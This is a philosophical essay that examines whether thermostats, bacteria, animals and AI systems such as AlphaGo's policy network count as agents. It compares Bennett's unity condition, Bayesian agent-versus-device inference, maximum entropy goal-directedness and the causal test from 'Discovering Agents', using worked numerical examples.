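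This objection, unlike a complaint about simplicity, applies equally to a chess program, however well it plays. It may also apply too widely, because natural selection gave the bacterium its attraction to food and gave people their hunger, so those goals are also derived, in a broad sense. The objector therefore has to explain why goals from natural selection count but goals from a designer don't. She might say that selection has no purposes, so the bacterium isn't serving anybody else's. She might instead say that a system's own goals are those that keep it alive, or those it acquires by learning.

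Wong discusses the view that digital systems have agency only through humans, because they act on behalf of people and organizations. Wong points out that this view, even if true, still implies that they act. An employee who files a report because her manager wants it filed is acting, although the goal came from him. The comparison isn't perfect, since she has adopted the goal in return for her wages and could refuse it, whereas a thermostat has a new target as soon as someone turns its dial from 65°F to 68°F.

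This suggests that the thermostat falls short as an agent because it lacks control over its goal, not because of where the goal came from. If so, the objection conflicts with one of Flint's proposed measures of optimization. Under that measure, the thermostat looks more like an agent because a small turn of the dial changes its target, while under the objection the same fact makes it look more like a tool.

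One could also choose a frame that includes the householder. The combined system of householder, thermostat and furnace has the goal of a warm room, and nobody outside it supplied that goal. The objector will probably reply that this system is an agent only because the householder is an agent.

### Responsibility and moral standing

People who make the practical version of the objection object to the consequences of calling something an agent. They assume that an agent can deserve praise or blame, or that it matters morally for its own sake. Timaite and Castelle rely on a link between agency and blame when they worry that companies will use talk of agents to escape responsibility for their products.

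The premise is false in its strong form. Steward thinks that only agents can be morally responsible, but she denies that all agents are. A dog that digs up a neighbour's roses has acted, but people don't hold it morally responsible. Moral standing doesn't follow from agency alone either. Many people tie it to the capacity to suffer, and a thermostat shows no sign of suffering.

Bad consequences would not make the theory false. If a payroll program is an agent, it remains one even when its owner's lawyers exploit that fact. The objection makes more sense as advice about terminology. Since "agent" suggests responsibility to many people, theorists might do better to call self-regulating systems something else. A defender could change the label and keep the theory, although that would be awkward for anyone who wanted to show that the standard conception is wrong about agency.

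Practical considerations can also favour a wider use of the word "agent". Wong observes that the question of which animals are agents became more prominent as people recognized the importance of animal rights. Wong also notes that some writers treat artificial systems as agents for ethical and practical reasons without asking how these systems could be agents. If such reasons can't establish that a machine is an agent, they also can't rule out thermostats as agents.

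The general answers to the over-attribution argument fare differently against each version:

| Version | Accept the result | Tighten the criterion | Make agency a matter of degree | Make it relative to a frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgement | Only with an explanation of why people judge otherwise | Yes | Yes, if "not an agent" can mean "hardly an agent" | Only if people are judging from one frame among several |
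| Loss of contrast | Only with further distinctions between agents | Yes | Yes, if the scale explains how people differ from thermostats | No, if the difference must lie in the systems |
| Derived goal | Only by denying that agents need goals of their own | Yes, by requiring such goals | Yes, if a goal can be more or less a system's own | Perhaps, by including the owner |
| Practical | Yes, if agency alone doesn't bring responsibility or standing | Yes | Yes, if only higher degrees bring them | Doubtful, since a firm could choose the frame that suits it |

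### What stricter criteria leave out

Tightening the criterion looks like the best answer to all four versions, but each new condition risks under-attribution. The standard theory has trouble accounting even for some things adult humans do. Steward points out that people pace for no particular reason, fidget, and do many things out of habit. It is hard to find a desire and a belief that cause someone to jiggle her foot, yet the movement doesn't just happen to her as a nosebleed does.

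The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar dispute about skilled activities such as driving and improvising jazz. Some philosophers think that one can explain these without ascribing mental representations to the person. Defenders of the standard theory reply that it doesn't require conscious thought about each movement, and that drivers' habits usually serve longer-term intentions, such as getting home. This reply is convincing for driving but less so for foot-jiggling, which may not serve any such intention.

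Steward's own view counts many animals as agents, but not machines. She holds that an agent has a two-way power, the power to do something or not to do it, and that by acting it settles what will happen to parts of its body, which nothing before the action had settled. Instinct may compel a cat to stalk a mouse, but the cat still settles which way to go, how fast to move and when to stop. A thermostat has nothing left to settle once the room has cooled to 64.5°F. Making it switch at random wouldn't make it an agent, because Steward also requires the whole animal to control what its parts do.

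On Steward's view, agency is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism were true, nobody would ever have acted, which would be the most extreme form of under-attribution. Steward replies that nothing currently known supports this conclusion, and that if physicists proved determinism, she would withdraw her claim that agency requires an open future. The reply is reasonable, but it suggests that she is more certain that people act than that action requires an open future. Someone who shares her priorities has a rather weak reason to exclude thermostats for being deterministic.

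Searle is less restrictive about machines than his remarks on thermostats might suggest. He thinks humans are a kind of machine, and that an artificial machine could have a mind if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He allows that Martians made of different material might have minds. But he denies that running a program is enough. He also doesn't say exactly which causal powers matter, so one can't use his view to decide whether a bacterium has them.

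In a 2025 essay, Wong asks whether artificial agency is possible. Wong thinks that AI researchers tend to assume it is, while philosophers have mostly passed over the question. Philosophers usually ask whether a behaviour is an action or merely happens to the agent, which presupposes that the thing can act. This assumption was harmless while they discussed only healthy adults.

Wong argues that criteria based on internal structure tend to be chauvinistic. Philosophers start with systems they already accept as agents, study how these work and require something similar of every other candidate. A system with a different structure then fails even though nobody has shown that its structure couldn't support agency. Behavioural criteria avoid this problem to some extent, but Wong thinks people would stop judging a system to be an agent if they discovered that nothing suitable inside it supported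 that judgement.

Wong tries both approaches on ChatGPT. In one study the essay cites, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time. Wong remains unconvinced, partly because ChatGPT did poorly on abstract reasoning puzzles and partly because nobody understood well how its structure produced its abilities. Later models do far better on such puzzles, but the lack of understanding is a more lasting reason for doubt. Wong leaves the question open and recommends combining evidence about behaviour with evidence about structure.

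The thermostat shows a limit to this advice. Engineers know what it does and how it works, but philosophers still disagree about whether it is an agent. More evidence about its behaviour or structure won't settle the matter until someone gives a reason why a particular kind of behaviour or structure should count as agency.

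## Requiring that a goal description explain more than a mechanical one

One reason to count something as an agent is that a description of its goals explains what a mechanical description would miss. Jonathan Bennett made this a requirement in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), where he asks why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by what it wants when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. The justification he recommends is that the goal groups together pieces of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the unity condition. He doesn't think it is enough that people often don't know the chemistry, or that they are free to look at the animal however they like.

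### An animal that responds to one chemical

Bennett imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of chemical C in the water. This description covers every episode with one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement, so an observer has no good reason to say that the animal wants food and thinks there is some nearby.

Suppose an animal gets food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, in response to various smells and sounds. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these episodes. The situations share only the fact that the animal can do something to get food, and the movements share only the fact that they get it. Since nobody can describe either group without mentioning food, Bennett thinks it is legitimate to say that the animal wants food.

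He relaxes the condition slightly to allow for mistakes. The situation only has to resemble, for that animal, situations where food is available, so a dog that digs at an empty burrow can still be trying to catch a rabbit.

The same test helps decide which goal an animal has. A monkey might give a warning call to make its companions climb a tree, or to make them think a leopard is nearby. The second description is better if the companions respond to leopards in several ways, and the monkey calls whenever any of these responses would be useful.

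A thermostat fails the unity condition, because its switching rule covers everything it does. Different makes have different parts, but the same rule describes them all, so their variety gives no reason to mention a goal either. Bennett suggests that this may be why people feel it is wrong to say that thermostats think and want. He doesn't think being an artifact disqualifies the thermostat. Dennett's enriched thermostat, which buys fuel and checks the weather stripping, would do much better, because these activities have little in common except that they keep the house warm.

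Bennett accepts that this makes the justification a matter of degree, but he points out that some things can be too low on the scale to qualify at all. He still ranks a thermostat above an ordinary vending machine, because the thermostat has what he calls the "bare skeleton" of wanting something and doing what brings it about, whereas a vending machine does nothing to get coins into itself.

A goal must also support predictions. Suppose the food-getting animal can now reach food only by digging, which nobody has seen it do. Its past behaviour might have been a collection of unrelated habits that all happened to produce food, in which case we would have no reason to expect it to dig. Bennett thinks we could have a reason through evolution, which may have kept the animal's mechanisms because they get food, or through learning, since the animal may have learned what works. He adds in passing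 that one form of special creation would also give us one, and a designer's plan could presumably play the same role for a machine.

The condition depends on what counts as one kind of stimulus. "A temperature below 64.5°F" sounds like one kind, and "a chess position in which White can force checkmate" doesn't. But someone whose language had a single short word for such positions might count them as one kind. Applying the condition to difficult cases requires a way to measure how simple a description is.

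### Comparing the descriptions with Bayes' rule

*Agents and Devices*, by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, replaces the yes-or-no question with a probability. An observer watches a system receive inputs and return outputs, and considers two families of hypotheses. One family consists of device descriptions, which are fixed rules from inputs to outputs. The other consists of goals, each with the assumption that the system usually does whatever best serves that goal. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

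P(agent | outputs, inputs) = G / (G + D)

D is the probability that the device family assigned to the observed outputs, given the inputs. To calculate it, the observer multiplies the weight she gave each device rule beforehand by the probability that rule assigned to those outputs, then adds up the results. G is the same sum for the family of goals. Bayes' rule also includes the prior probability of each family, but Orseau and colleagues set both at one half, so they cancel out.

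To predict behaviour from a goal, an observer needs a model of the environment to work out which action would best serve the goal. Because the system may also make mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume that it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over possible values of ε.

In the ideal version of the method, a device rule that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The observer can weight goals in the same way. This is a mathematical version of preferring simple explanations, and a rule with a long list of exceptions gets less weight because it takes more bits to write down.

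### A thermostat with invented numbers

Suppose a thermostat switches at exactly 65°F and takes ten readings, six below that temperature and four above. It turns the heater on after each low reading and off after each high one.

The observer considers four device rules, each with a weight of 1/4: heat when it is cold, heat when it is warm, always heat, and never heat. She also considers four goals with the same weights: keep the room near 65°F, keep it away from 65°F, make it as hot as possible, and make it as cold as possible. She assumes that the right rule or goal has a 90% chance of predicting any one output correctly.

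"Heat when it is cold" fits all ten outputs, so it gives them a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.349. The other rules fit too badly to matter much, so D is about 0.349/4, or 0.087. "Keep the room near 65°F" also fits all ten outputs, so G is 0.087 too, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is exactly one half. More readings would not help, because every goal on her list makes the same predictions as one of the rules.

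Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the rule "if it is colder than the setting, heat" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

Now suppose the observer allows for devices that distinguish very cold, cold, warm and very warm readings, and that these categories contain three, three, two and two of the ten readings. There are then 16 possible device rules, each weighted 1/16. D falls to about 0.022, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent rises to about 80%. If she instead keeps the four rules and extends the list of goals to 16 in the same way, the probability falls to about 20%, even though the thermostat behaves identically in all three cases.

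### Paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moved one square at a time. Like the cardboard triangles in Heider and Simmel's film, it needed no goals of its own, because the experimenters could steer it.

The device rules chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the square ahead. There were 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. There were only four goals, one for each balloon. The odds in this table follow from the probabilities that the paper reports:

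| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | Agent, if agents can change goals | 700 trillion to 1 |
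| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle has better odds of being an agent when it takes a slow path to a balloon than when it takes a direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon on the slow path was hard to reach, which made up for the triangle's detours.

The result for the path with two destinations depends heavily on which kinds of agent the observer considers. If the observer considers only agents that can't change their goals, the same path favours a device by about a trillion to one. The result for the path along the walls may also depend on which goals the observer considers. People might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but this goal wasn't on the list. Orseau and colleagues think that the path no longer looks like an agent's once someone has stated the simple turning rule. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare the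 rule with the goal of avoiding walls.

Neither family predicted the random path well. Giving each of the four moves an equal chance would have predicted it slightly better than either. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it only compares the two families with each other and doesn't measure how well either one predicts the path.

### Why the go network is easier to classify

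AlphaGo's policy network is a much less borderline case. A device description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. The network also meets Bennett's condition, because the many positions it faces and the moves it makes have little in common except that the moves tend to win. On either approach, it doesn't matter that the network is frozen and doesn't search ahead.

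The verdict can change, though, depending on how long the observer watches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network's weights take 1,000,000 bits to write down and that the goal, together with the rules of go, takes 10,000. The weights predict every move exactly. The goal leaves two bits of uncertainty per move on average, because the network doesn't always play the best move. The device description is 990,000 bits longer at the start but saves two bits per move, so it becomes the shorter explanation after 495,000 moves, or about 5,000 games. An observer who watched for long enough would conclude that the network was a device, even though its play hadn't changed. She could avoid this by adding the network's typical mistakes to the goal hypothesis, but that would make the hypothesis longer.

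Orseau and colleagues discuss a different difficulty. If the device family contains every possible program, it includes programs that work out the best way to reach a goal and then do it. These programs are mechanical descriptions only in name, but including them means that the device family's disadvantage relative to goal descriptions can never exceed the length of such a program's planning part.

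They suggest counting computing time as well as length, since working out good moves takes a long time. But the agent family's planning time isn't counted, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals, for example a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. This may work, but there is no obvious reason why the penalty should be exactly twice as large, and the choice could determine whether a thermostat counts as an agent.

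### Comparing a goal with chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett's idea that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behaviour. However, it compares goal-based predictions with random guessing instead of with a device description. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function (a numerical score for outcomes).

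Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The observer doesn't assume that the mouse is perfectly competent. She considers every level of success it could have and, for each level, assumes as little else as possible. ("Maximum entropy" refers to this, since entropy is a measure of uncertainty.) For a single decision, her predictions have this form:

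predicted probability of action a = exp(β × U(a)) / (the sum of exp(β × U) over all available actions)

U(a) is the expected utility of action a, and β represents how reliably the system picks better actions. If β is zero, it chooses at random, and if β is very large, it nearly always chooses the best action. The observer uses whichever β predicts the system best. Then, for a choice among n actions:

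MEG = the average of log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/n)

If there are several decisions, MEG adds their scores. For the mouse, the best β gives predictions of 80% and 20%. The average logarithm is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system choosing at random scores zero, that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. If the observer doesn't know what the goal might be, she can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score.

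They tried the measure in a simulated four-by-ten grid, where a program has to reach the far corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the program's moves more random, its score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. They say the score fell overall because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When they searched for the most predictive utility function instead, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it was aiming for those in particular.

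In the example with ten readings, the thermostat always chooses the option that brings the room closer to 65°F, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69 for each decision and 6.9 in total. MEG doesn't compare the goal description with the simple switching rule, so the rule doesn't lower the score. MEG therefore omits the part of Bennett's condition that excluded the thermostat. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this omission, since they call goal-directedness a key aspect of agency but don't claim it is all of agency.

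The measure does separate the thermostat from more complicated systems to some extent. A go player with 200 legal moves could score up to 5.3 for a single decision. But a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display could score about 18.4 for a single sum, if the goal is to display the right answer. MacDermott and colleagues warn that such scores reveal little, because any deterministic system gets the highest possible score for some goal that concerns only its own outputs. It is more useful to measure a system's effects on something else, but the observer has to choose what that is.

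They describe several other limits. Calculating MEG requires being able to try out different policies in the environment, and may be impractical for large systems. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. A low score may mean only that the observer didn't measure what the system was aiming for.

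### A mouse with no cheese to find

A thermostat whose heater is disconnected can't affect the temperature, so its MEG for keeping the room at 65°F is zero. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a similar problem with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does will get it any cheese, so searching for cheese and wandering about are equally good strategies.

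They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. That seems backwards. All the mouse's possible strategies score zero, so MEG misses a real search rather than detecting one that isn't there. But the example does show that MEG doesn't separate having a goal from being able to affect whether one reaches it. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that may help, which Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss. It first estimates what a system can do and then measures how far the system uses those abilities for the task. For the thermostat, this might mean testing it with a working heater first.

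Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger objection about how precisely one can specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They argue that a score measures only how well a particular model fits a system, so it can't be an objective measure of a property of the system itself. Bennett's monkey example suggests that observers can settle some of these questions by looking at how an animal behaves in other circumstances, though he agrees that some may have no answer. How well a given model fits a given system is also an objective matter, even though the observer chooses which models to compare.

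### A goal for every system

Behaviour alone can't separate agents from everything else, for a mathematical reason. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that any system's behaviour is the best possible for some goal, given some beliefs about its surroundings. A calculator, for example, can be described as believing that it can't succeed unless it displays exactly the numbers it does. Their *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the full proofs and also shows that a goal and beliefs of this kind can uniquely specify a system's behaviour only if the behaviour isn't random.

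McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' approach, because it means that no pattern of behaviour is unique to agents. I don't think it refutes that approach. Orseau and colleagues already accept that one can describe every physical system either way. The calculator's contrived goal has to include everything the calculator does, so it is no shorter than the device rule and doesn't unify the calculator's behaviour any further. The result does show that the approach relies entirely on the preference for simple descriptions to distinguish agents from devices. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better than others, and they suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and computing power.

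McGregor and colleagues show that contrived attributions of goals and beliefs can satisfy even a requirement like McCarthy's, that a system's beliefs change sensibly as it receives new information. If a system acts optimally for some goal and beliefs, then after its next input and output it still acts optimally for an updated version of them. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the extra assumption that the system hasn't succeeded yet. The system can ignore the possibility that it has, because only the first success counts in their framework. This guarantee can fail for systems with limited memory.

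Work from 2026 hasn't resolved the matter. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats defining goals and beliefs mathematically as an open problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experimenters who can design a system's environments can in principle identify its goal. But this requires strong assumptions, including that a goal-directed system maximizes utility perfectly, so such experiments are better for finding out which goal a system has than whether it has one. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that observer-based approaches don't explain how a system starts to act and may give different results depending on how much agency the observer assumes. Kagan and colleagues add that people who infer agency only from behaviour can't distinguish an agent from something that merely behaves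 like one.

### When somebody works out the mechanism

If agency depends on the lack of a good mechanical description, a system may stop being an agent when somebody finds one. Suppose a researcher discovered that the long list of weights in AlphaGo's policy network could be replaced by a page of simple rules about where to play. The mechanical description would become much shorter and the probability of agency would fall, although the network would still make the same moves. This is hard to accept, because few people would say that a dog stopped being an agent if scientists worked out how its brain produced its behaviour.

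A defender can reply that agency depends on the simplest possible description of a system, whether or not anyone has found it. On this view, the network was never an agent, and the researcher merely discovered this. Agency then doesn't depend on what people know, but no general procedure can find the shortest description of a system, so we could rarely be certain that anything complicated was an agent.

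The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This difference probably doesn't matter much for a Go-playing network if its two descriptions differ by hundreds of thousands of bits, but it can easily reverse the verdict on a thermostat, because both of its descriptions fit on one line. The method is therefore least reliable for the simple systems that people use as counterexamples to inclusive theories.

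According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett and others use the same kind of comparison to answer the worry that thermometers might have beliefs. As with Wooldridge and Jennings's "simplest" description, the better explanation may be better for a particular person or better overall. Orseau and colleagues openly choose the first, describing their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. That is consistent, but it means they can only say how likely a thermostat is to be an agent from a given observer's point of view, not that it simply isn't one.

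Bennett's condition is less vulnerable to this problem. Whether one kind of stimulus comes before every episode of food-getting depends mostly on the animal. Even someone who fully understood the human brain would presumably find no single stimulus and movement common to cooking lunch, ordering it and stealing it.

### Complicated systems that pass

To count as an agent, a system that lacks a short mechanical description must also have a goal that predicts its behaviour well, which the random path did not. Some systems that few people would call agents do have such a goal. Filan's liver is probably an example. Its chemistry would take a long time to describe, whereas "it keeps the blood healthy" is short and predicts a good deal. The liver also deals with many substances in many different ways that have little in common except that they serve this end. It seems to meet Bennett's condition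 more easily than a thermostat does, and he can't exclude it for being the wrong sort of thing, because he says the condition concerns only the degree and kind of complexity in patterns of behaviour.

A badly written program may also seem to pass this test. Suppose engineers have added thousands of overlapping rules to an office building's heating controls over the years. "It keeps the offices comfortable" would be far shorter than the list of rules. But if one simple rule turned out to have exactly the same effects, the mechanical description would again be better. Untidy programming shouldn't turn a heating system into an agent, which is another reason to use the simplest possible description rather than the simplest one anyone has found.

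| Case | Unity condition | Devices compared with agents | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Fails | Device | Zero, if it has no options |
| Pocket calculator | Fails: the rules of arithmetic cover it | Probably a device | High only for goals about its own display |
| Thermostat | Fails: one switching rule covers it | About even | The maximum for a choice of on or off |
| Chess program | Passes | Agent | High, if it plays well |
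| Frozen go policy | Passes | Agent, at least at first | High |
| Bacterium | Fails, if one rule covers its swimming | Depends on how simple the rule is | Above zero, if it finds food more often than by chance |
| Adult human | Passes | Agent | High for many goals |

The bacterium is the hardest case for anyone who uses the unity condition to defend an inclusive theory. If it finds food by following one simple rule, such as changing direction when food becomes scarcer, it is like the animal that responds to chemical C. The condition would then exclude the bacterium for the same reason it excludes the thermostat. A defender could look for more variety in the bacterium's other behaviour, since Bennett allows that a creature's simple responses may count as goal-directed if it is complex enough in other ways. She could also claim that a bacterium has something a thermostat lacks even if its behaviour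 is equally simple, but then the unity condition would no longer distinguish them.

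## Requiring sensitivity to what one's actions bring about

One can ask whether a system follows its rule because of what the rule achieves, instead of comparing descriptions of the system. A thermostat would keep turning on the heater in a cold room even if the heater made the room colder, whereas a person who felt a cold draught after pressing the switch would soon stop pressing it.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

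They claim two advantages over Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing descriptions. That method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may wrongly classify the rock as an agent because the rock is exactly the right size to stop the water. It also works poorly when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because every description is so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. This is roughly why its result for the thermostat was inconclusive.

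### A mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should choose left instead. It should also choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, because it will then usually slip to the right.

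Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal graph, a diagram where an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first directly changes the second. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a mechanism variable, which represents how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese usually is, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

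An experimenter can then test for arrows between the mechanisms by changing one, holding the others fixed apart from the policy, and checking whether the policy changes too. If it does, she draws an arrow from the changed mechanism to the policy. For the mouse, these arrows point in the opposite direction to the ordinary ones, from the later effects of the choice back to the rule for choosing.

The mouse must have a chance to find out about the change. One way is to put it on the ice many times and wait until its behaviour settles. If the experimenter secretly moved the cheese just once after the mouse had learned where it usually was, the mouse would go the wrong way, but this wouldn't show that it couldn't adapt.

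Two more tests identify what the mouse is deciding and what it is aiming at:

- The experimenter makes the mouse land on a random square whatever it chooses. If its policy then stops responding to where the cheese is, it was responding because of what its choice would bring about.
- She makes the chance of getting cheese the same on every square. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

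*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, defines intention in a way that can similarly be used to infer the intentions of learning systems and language models from how they behave.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the policy with the best expected result. Another is that only decisions respond to their own effects in the way the tests detect. Because the proof assumes this, it can't show that everything that responds in this way is an agent. When the assumptions don't hold, the procedure can make mistakes, such as counting a person and a robot as one agent if they share exactly the same goal.

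### Rewiring the heater

Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's furnace with a cooling unit, so that "on" now cools the room. The variables are the switch, the room's temperature, and how close that temperature is to 65°F. The test is whether the thermostat's switching rule changes when the effect of the switch does.

In this example, the house is the same as before, it is 50°F outside, and the unit removes heat as fast as the furnace used to add it. When the room cools to 64.5°F, the thermostat switches the unit on. The room is at about 57°F after an hour and 51°F after two, and the unit stays on the whole time because every reading is below 64.5°F. In summer, the thermostat would switch the unit off once the room reached 65.5°F, when cooling would be useful.

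The thermostat's rule doesn't change when the effect of its switch changes, so the causal graph has no arrow from that effect to the rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent.

In the open-window case, by contrast, the thermostat compensates by applying the same rule to different readings. Feedback corrects the temperature but not the rule, so a system can have perfect negative feedback and still fail this test.

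However, it is easy to build a thermostat that passes. Suppose an engineer adds an instruction to swap "on" and "off" if the room moves further from 65°F for ten minutes after the thermostat switches. On a hot day, the rewired thermostat would make one mistake and then keep the room near 65°F. A weak furnace on a cold night would wrongly trigger the swap. But the thermostat would adapt to a change in what its actions do, and few people would call it an agent because of one more instruction.

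A defender of the definition could say that the system's policy hasn't really changed, because the system has followed one slightly longer rule all along. But the same may be true of a mouse, whose brain presumably learns according to fixed rules. One can describe any learner either as changing its policy or as following a fixed rule that takes its past into account. The definition therefore needs a principled way to distinguish the policy from whatever changes it.

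A reader makes a related complaint in a comment on the online summary of *Discovering Agents*. The reader says the paper never explains how to tell mechanism variables from ordinary ones, and that it assumes policies change only slowly, although people can change theirs after a single event. *Discovering Agents* partly answers this by considering the same situation repeated many times and counting anything that stays the same within a round but can change between rounds as a mechanism. This works well for a mouse that an experimenter keeps putting back on the ice, but it is harder to say what a round is for a thermostat that runs all winter.

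### The thermostat together with its designers

Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat does count as an agent when it is considered together with the process that created it. If its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was warm.

They say much the same about policies trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose the rules of go changed so that the player with less territory won. A frozen policy would keep playing to gain territory and lose, but a new policy trained under the new rules would play differently. They conclude that the training process is an agent, but that the policy it produces generally isn't. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

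That is probably true, but it does little to show that the thermostat is an agent. Filan's bottle cap passes the same test, since manufacturers would make caps from another material if water leaked through this one. So does the rock in the pipe, if a plumber chose it for its size. In each case the designer, manufacturer or plumber would adapt, rather than the object. Kenton and colleagues want to know where goal-directed behaviour comes from, so it makes sense for them to include these people. But if the question is whether the thermostat itself is an agent, the answer is already no, for a reason close to the objection from derived goals.

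The commenter on the online summary also points out that most people think of agents as physical things. A thermostat combined with its design history is a strange object to call an agent. The commenter suggests a different word, such as "consequentialist", for what the paper defines.

In a later reply to readers, one of the researchers argued that a spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. On this view, the reflex therefore inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The researcher suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves. A human would be one, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

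The reply presents these thoughts as half-developed, but the distinction is useful because it separates people, who adapt by themselves, from thermostats and frozen policies, which generally don't. But if the chemical that a bacterium swims towards became poisonous, the bacterium might keep swimming towards it and die, and only its descendants would come to avoid it. By this distinction, the bacterium then wouldn't be a proper agent, and defenders of inclusive theories would lose their best example against the standard conception.

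### Dretske on learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and later papers, looked at how a system's signals come to control its behaviour. He held that behaviour is action only if thought governs it, and that this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives his conditions for an output to be an action:

- The system has an internal state that is correlated with some feature of its environment.
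- It learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Butlin illustrates them with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When red pellets are in front of the bird, its visual system goes into a certain state. At first this state has no particular effect on the bird's behavior. Then the bird happens to peck at some pellets, finds they taste good, and learns to peck whenever the state occurs. If the state had occurred in response to red gravel instead, the bird wouldn't have learned this. The fact that the state indicates pellets therefore helps to explain why it now causes pecking. Dretske concluded that the state has come to represent the pellets, and even that being in it amounts to believing they are there.

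A thermostat also has a state that indicates something, since its metal strip bends when the room is cold. This correlation helps explain why an engineer connected the strip to the heater, but only because the engineer knew what the bending meant. The thermostat didn't learn anything, so its output isn't an action.

Dretske also discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. It must have some internal state that tracks the season, but it didn't learn to respond to that state.

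Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or design could produce the same one. Butlin replies that plants and simple artifacts would otherwise count as agents, but admits that this reply is unsatisfying. He adds that an agent should perhaps have some independence from the information that shaped its original form. One could also say that what the bird's visual state indicated made a difference to that individual bird, whereas no individual plant has benefited from learning what its own state indicated. This difference is real, but Dennett was asking whether it separates acting from not acting. Butlin grants Dretske the point without trying to settle that question.

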